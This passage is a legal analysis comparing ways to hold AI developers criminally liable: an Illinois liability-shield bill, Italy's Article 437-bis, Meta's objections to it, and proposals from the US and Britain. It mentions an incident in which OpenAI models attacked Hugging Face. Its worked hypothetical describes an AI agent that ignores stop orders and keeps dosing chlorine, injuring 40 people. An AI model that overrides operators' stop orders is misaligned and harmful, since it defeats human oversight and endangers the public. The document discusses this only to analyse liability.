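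On the public evidence, a conviction for recklessness seems unlikely but conceivable. It might be easier to secure in an English court, where prosecutors would need to prove only that somebody saw a risk and unreasonably took it. A second incident of the same kind would be much harder to defend. Slabe notes that OpenAI's own account, published on 26 August, called the episode a "warning shot". After describing it that way, the company could hardly claim later that it was unaware of the danger.

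### Illinois and the recklessness shield

Lawmakers in Illinois considered using recklessness for the opposite purpose, to protect developers from being sued. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026, and Cutinello describes it as an OpenAI initiative. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused either through weapons of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human.

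To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks. It could write the protocol itself. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

The shield would have covered most of what victims usually sue for. In an ordinary civil case, victims only have to show that the defendant was careless, and for some very dangerous activities they don't have to show carelessness at all. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set the bar "very low" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called its approach "pretty indefensible", and Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious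 harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

The bill's wording made the shield even stronger than its critics suggested. Critical harms included those that a model had "materially enabled", such as a terrorist attack, but a developer lost its protection only if it had itself "caused" the harm. A company that recklessly released a model could therefore have argued that the terrorist had caused the attack. The bill also did not define recklessness. If judges had used the criminal definition, victims would have had to prove something close to a crime before they could collect any money, without a prosecutor's powers to search and subpoena.

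OpenAI soon retreated, telling the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to a report reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, which required outside audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), about two weeks before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

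## AI offences enacted and proposed

Article 437-bis of the Italian criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by imprisonment, to endanger others by leaving safety measures out of certain AI systems. The government gave it final approval on 4 August 2026, in a decree that adapts Italian law to the EU AI Act. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the decree appeared in the official gazette on 15 September and took effect on 30 September. The offence does not cover anything done before then, because Italy's constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

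### What Italy punishes

The government sent Parliament a draft in June, Governo italiano's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026). Under its main offence, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

1. The AI system was "high-risk", as the EU AI Act uses the term.
2. The defendant failed to adopt human oversight, or technical safety measures that were prescribed for the system and suitable for preventing malfunctions or tampering.
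3. The omission created a concrete danger to life or safety.
4. The defendant acted with intent or gross negligence.

The omission can occur while someone is designing, training, producing, selling or professionally using the system. A second offence covers people who create a concrete danger by altering a high-risk system.

| Conduct | Danger to life or to an individual's safety | Danger to public safety or the security of the state |
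|---|---|---|
| Leaving out safety measures or oversight, with intent | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| The same, through gross negligence | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Altering a system, with intent | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The second row applies a rule in the draft that cuts the sentence by between a sixth and a third for gross negligence. The first row is affected by a drafting mistake in the June text, which lists danger to public safety under both sentence ranges for leaving out safety measures. A developer who endangered a city might therefore face a maximum of five years or of eight. The table uses the higher range, as the government's own explanation does. NT+ Diritto gives the same prison terms for the published decree, but mentions only the security of the state as a reason for the higher ones.

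*Intelligenza artificiale* (Rinaldini, 2026), a commentary in an Italian criminal law journal, considers the requirement of concrete danger an important limit because it keeps mere gaps in a company's procedures out of the criminal courts. Unlike American pollution statutes, the Italian draft does not require the danger to be imminent. Judges will have to decide how probable the harm must be, and creating a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic could be hard to prosecute in Italy too.

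Like German law, Italian law has no category of recklessness, and treats someone who foresaw a harm as acting with intent only if he accepted it. The leading case concerned a fire that killed seven workers at ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin in 2007. The chief executive had postponed spending on fire safety because the plant was due to close. A trial court convicted him of intentional killing, but the appeal judges thought he had not accepted that anyone would die and reduced the conviction to negligent killing. Italy's highest court agreed in 2014.

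That distinction matters less under Article 437-bis. If a manager ignored a warning about one person's safety, prosecutors could seek up to five years for intent or a little over four for gross negligence, so they would lose little by charging the offence that is easier to prove. American water law has no middle tier like gross negligence, which is why the plant manager who read the engineer's memo was so hard to classify. The explanatory report that came with the draft, Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), says the government chose gross negligence to punish only glaring failures of care, not every departure from a technical standard in a field where the standards change quickly.

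Rinaldini reports that the final decree, unlike the June draft, has separate rules for hospitals and other professional users of high-risk systems who intentionally leave out human oversight.

A company is liable if one of its managers or other staff commits the crime in its interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that the advantage can be money saved on safety checks or an earlier launch. Under the general Italian rules on corporate liability, the company can be liable even if nobody identifies the offender, which is useful when several hundred people worked on a system. If the offender was a senior manager, the company can defend itself by proving it had an effective compliance programme that the manager fraudulently evaded.

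The fine is 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A judge values each quota at between €258 and €1,549, depending largely on the company's finances, so the maximum is about €1.5 million. The EU AI Act already allows administrative fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of most high-risk duties. The criminal fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but the court must also confiscate any profit from the crime. The court can suspend licences, exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies, or ban it from advertising. The government left out the most severe sanction in Italian corporate law, a ban on carrying on the business, because it thought this disproportionate.

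### Does it cover frontier training?

Article 437-bis includes training in its list of phases, but in most cases it probably doesn't apply to the companies that train the most capable models, because of the words "high-risk".

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly because of its intended use. One group consists of products that must pass an outside assessment under other European laws, including many medical devices, and the safety components of such products. The other is a list of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, policing and border control. In Rinaldini's example, an industrial company that uses AI to filter job applications could fall within the offence even though its business has nothing to do with technology.

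The AI Act treats general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train, as a separate category from high-risk systems, with separate duties. The Italian government's explanatory report lists both terms among those the decree takes from the Act, but the definition of the new crime uses only "high-risk system". Italian judges cannot extend a crime by analogy. A developer could therefore train a model that helps novices make pathogens, publish its weights without safeguards, and not commit this offence.

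The requirement of danger to life narrows the crime further. Leaving human oversight out of recruitment software may be unfair to thousands of applicants but will rarely endanger anyone's life. The crime therefore matters mostly for high-risk systems that can also injure people, such as those used in medical devices, machinery, water and power supply, or the sorting of emergency calls.

A frontier developer could still be liable if it sold a product for a high-risk use. But if a customer puts a general-purpose system to such a use, the AI Act generally treats the customer as the provider. The legal duty then falls on a company that may be unable to retrain the model or find out what the developer's tests showed.

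The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, according to Meta's *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*. Article 437-bis punishes the omission of prescribed measures, so until then a defendant could argue that the AI Act does not yet prescribe any. Prosecutors might be able to rely on older rules, such as those for medical devices, but the new crime may apply to few omissions in its first fourteen months.

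Italy could extend the offence to frontier developers by making it cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, but prosecutors would then have to rely on the AI Act's vaguer duties for those models.

### Meta's objections

Meta sent its paper to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies while they were examining the June draft. The company develops AI models and has an obvious interest in avoiding prison terms for its staff, although it left open whether it makes or uses any high-risk systems. It also overstated the penalty as three to ten years, a range that the draft applies only to people who alter a system and endanger the public or the state.

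Meta's main complaint is that the draft is vague. A judge would decide afterwards whether a developer's measures had been "suitable", and the draft refers to no technical standard that the developer could have checked beforehand. Meta says that even experts disagree about what is adequate. The complaint has some force, but Meta overlooks the word "prescribed". On the most natural reading, technical measures must be both prescribed and suitable, so a prosecutor first has to find a rule that required them. This makes the offence closer to a permit offence than Meta admits. However, "prescribed" does not clearly apply to human oversight, which the draft mentions in a separate clause.

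Rinaldini views the law more favourably and praises its narrow scope, but shares part of this worry. Even a diligent company can find it hard to predict how a complex system will behave, and Rinaldini hopes judges will not interpret gross negligence so broadly that it becomes strict liability in practice.

Meta also objects that "alteration" is undefined and might cover software updates and routine testing. The government's explanatory report says the offence is aimed at people without lawful control over the system, such as saboteurs. The article itself does not contain this limit, and Parliament could have asked for it. But an engineer who installs an update would be liable only if they also intentionally created a concrete danger, so ordinary maintenance seems fairly safe from prosecution.

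The lack of a safe harbour is a better objection. Meta argues that a company could meet every requirement of the AI Act, pass its conformity assessment, install strong safeguards and still be prosecuted. Such a company would usually have a good defence, since it has not left out any prescribed measure. Meta also criticises a clause under which compliance is no excuse, but that clause applies only to civil suits. Still, nothing in the draft guarantees an acquittal.

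The Italian government's report says that the gross negligence standard for AI follows a 2017 reform of medical liability. Under that reform, doctors whose lack of skill harms a patient can escape punishment if they followed official guidelines that suited the case. Italy adopted the standard of fault for AI but not this protection. Official guidance for high-risk AI was not ready in June, which explains the omission but also supports Meta's point.

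Meta warns that the offence exposes engineers and compliance staff, because it applies to "whoever" fails to adopt the measures. Foreign companies have some reason to worry, because in 2010 a Milan court gave three Google executives suspended prison sentences over a video that users had uploaded, though an appeal court later acquitted them. The government's report says the list of phases is meant to cover the people and businesses with duties under the AI Act, namely providers, importers, distributors and professional users. A junior engineer is usually none of these, but a company can only carry out its duties through its staff, and prosecutors may charge whoever is easiest to identify.

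Meta proposed limiting guilt to people who had a specific duty under the AI Act and actual operational control of the system. The amendment seems sensible and resembles the American requirement that a responsible corporate officer have had the power to prevent the violation. It would protect an engineer who lacked the authority to delay a release. It might also protect the executive who overruled her, unless "operational control" included the power to give orders.

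Meta's argument about users is weaker. Meta accuses the government of blaming designers for what malicious users decide to do, but the main offence punishes designers for leaving out a safeguard. That omission is wrong even if a malicious user then takes advantage of it.

Finally, Meta argues that Italy has departed from EU law, because the AI Act relies on administrative fines and a company could follow it in 26 countries but face prison in the 27th. According to Meta, Denmark is the only other member state so far to have adopted criminal provisions for the act, and those provide only for fines. However, the act requires member states to set their own penalties and expressly allows non-monetary measures, and Meta concedes that they have discretion over criminal law. A developer that left out a prescribed safeguard would also be breaking the law in the other 26 countries, where only the punishment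 would differ. A conflict would arise if an Italian judge convicted someone for measures that European regulators had accepted as sufficient, and the EU's Court of Justice might then have to decide.

### Four other designs

Italy's offence punishes a dangerous omission. Others have proposed offences based on the technology itself, the failure to prevent harm, or the harm alone. Britain already has a law against misleading a regulator about the safety of self-driving vehicles.

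Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI in the United States and imprison offenders for up to 20 years. A ban avoids argument over whether a risk was justified, because lawmakers have already decided that it never is. But its effect depends heavily on the state of mind prosecutors must prove. The federal ban on biological weapons, for example, punishes people who "knowingly" develop them. If an AI ban used the same word, courts would have to decide whether a developer is guilty if it knew it was training a model, or only if it knew the model would be superintelligent. Courts have disagreed over a similar question in water pollution cases.

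If a ban specified no state of mind, judges would probably add one. In *Staples*, the machine-gun case, the Supreme Court required proof of knowledge partly because the maximum sentence was ten years, and a 20-year maximum would strengthen that argument. Any such ban also needs a definition that a company can apply before it trains the model, since nobody can be sure in advance how capable the result will be. A limit on the computing used in training would be easy to check but might ban harmless models and miss efficient, dangerous ones. A limit based on abilities would match the danger more closely, but a company might discover that it had crossed the limit only after committing the crime.

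Under Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence, a developer whose AI causes serious harm is guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions. Placing this burden on the developer suits AI because the company, unlike a prosecutor, starts with the test records and engineers who understand the system. Britain has used the same structure for bribery since 2011 and for fraud by large organisations since September 2025.

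One of the few contested British cases suggests that the defence can be hard to establish. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, discovered that its former managing director had agreed to pay bribes to win office contracts, and reported this to the police. At trial in 2018 it argued that such a small firm did not need elaborate controls, but the jury convicted it. A frontier developer has far more money for compliance than Skansen had, but less established practice to point to. Jurors who have just heard about the victims may find it hard to believe that any precautions were reasonable.

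Krook draws an analogy with chemical pollution and argues for strict liability. Someone who releases a toxic chemical can be liable for the damage even if he was careful, and so would an AI developer be for the harm its system causes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 why this can work better than a rule based on fault. A company that pays only when it is careless has no financial reason to worry about the harm its product does when it is careful. Under strict liability, it has to consider whether to release the product at all. Strict liability also removes one reason to avoid testing, because a company is liable even if it didn't know about the danger.

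These are good arguments for making developers pay compensation, but they are less persuasive for making them criminally liable. Under strict liability, courts would convict a developer that had tested its model for a year as well as one that had done no testing, although few people would think them equally blameworthy. The comparison with chemicals is also imperfect because AI has no equivalent discharge to measure. Lawmakers would have to define the harm instead, and prosecutors could not act until it happened.

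Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 concentrates on the safety information that companies give the authorities. A company that wants to put self-driving vehicles on the road needs government authorisation and must take responsibility for how they drive. It commits an offence if it provides false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information it has a duty to provide. It has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the information, who can be guilty too. The maximum sentence is normally two years in prison, but 14 if the false or missing information concerned something that led to a death or serious injury. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

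In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to the US federal safety regulator left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Because the offence was false reporting, prosecutors could show that the report was false by comparing it with the video, and did not have to show that the car's software was defective or that anyone had designed it recklessly.

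Like other laws against lying, the British offence does not cover people who are reckless but honest. However, it is part of a licensing system, and a regulator that receives an honest report can refuse to authorise the vehicle. An AI law that copied the offence without the power to refuse would omit the part of the system that can stop honest but reckless developers.

### One release under five laws

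Suppose a frontier developer is about to release an AI agent that can operate a customer's computers. Two weeks before the launch, an engineer emails the head of product to say that the agent ignored an order to stop in 3 of 200 tests, and asks for a month to fix it. The head of product replies that the launch date stands. Three months later, a water company is using the agent to control its chemical dosing. An operator orders it to stop, but the agent keeps adding chlorine, and 40 people go to hospital with serious injuries.

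Under Italy's offence, once the AI Act's duties apply, the result would depend on what the developer had sold. If it marketed the agent as a safety system for waterworks, the agent was high-risk, and the AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt it. The email shows the head of product knew that interruption did not always work. A prosecutor would then have a strong case for gross negligence and could argue for intent. The email's figures would also help to prove danger. If an operator has to stop the agent once a week, and each stop order has a 1.5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 54 per cent.

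If the developer had instead sold the agent as a general assistant, and its terms of use prohibited using it to control a water supply, the head of product would probably not be guilty, even though he ignored the same email. Investigators would turn to the water company.

The American ban would not apply, because an agent that can run a dosing system is not superintelligent. If the agent did meet the definition, the developer would commit the crime by building it, whether or not anyone had sent a warning.

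Slabe's offence fits the facts well. The prosecutor would have to prove that the developer's AI caused the injuries, and the developer would then have to persuade the jury that launching without the repair was reasonable. The developer would probably fail, since the repair would have taken only a month. It might do better to argue that the water company caused the injuries by giving the agent a job it was never meant to do. The head of product would not be charged, because only a company can commit this offence.

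Under strict liability, the developer would be guilty if its agent caused the injuries, and the email would matter only when the judge set the fine. A rival whose agent had passed 10,000 tests before failing in the same way would also be guilty.

A law for AI agents modelled on the British approach might require developers to report safety tests before release. If the developer told the regulator that the agent always obeyed orders to stop, or left out the three failures, it would be guilty unless it could prove due diligence. The injuries would raise the maximum sentence to 14 years. But if it reported all three failures and the regulator still approved the release, it would commit no offence, even though the head of product had made the same decision.

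If the operator cuts the power in time and nobody falls ill, Slabe's offence no longer applies because there was no serious harm. Nor does strict liability, unless lawmakers follow pollution law more closely and punish the release itself. The Italian charge still applies, as does the charge of misleading the regulator, though with a maximum of two years. The email and the decision to ignore it are the same as before, so liability under a law meant to prevent disasters should not depend on how quickly an operator cuts the power.

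| Design | What must be proved | Who bears the burden | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Article 437-bis | A missing safeguard in a high-risk system, concrete danger, and intent or gross negligence | The prosecution, though a company may have to prove that its compliance programme was effective | It leaves out most frontier models |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | That the system is superintelligent, and probably that the developer knew it | The prosecution | Nobody can apply the definition before training |
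| Slabe's failure to prevent | Serious harm caused by the developer's AI | The prosecution for the harm, the company for its precautions | It applies only after the harm, and executives escape |
| Krook's strict liability | Harm caused by the AI | The prosecution, but it need not prove fault | It treats careful and careless developers alike |
| Britain's false-information offences, adapted to AI | False, misleading or withheld safety information | The prosecution for the information, the company for due diligence | An honest but reckless developer commits no offence |
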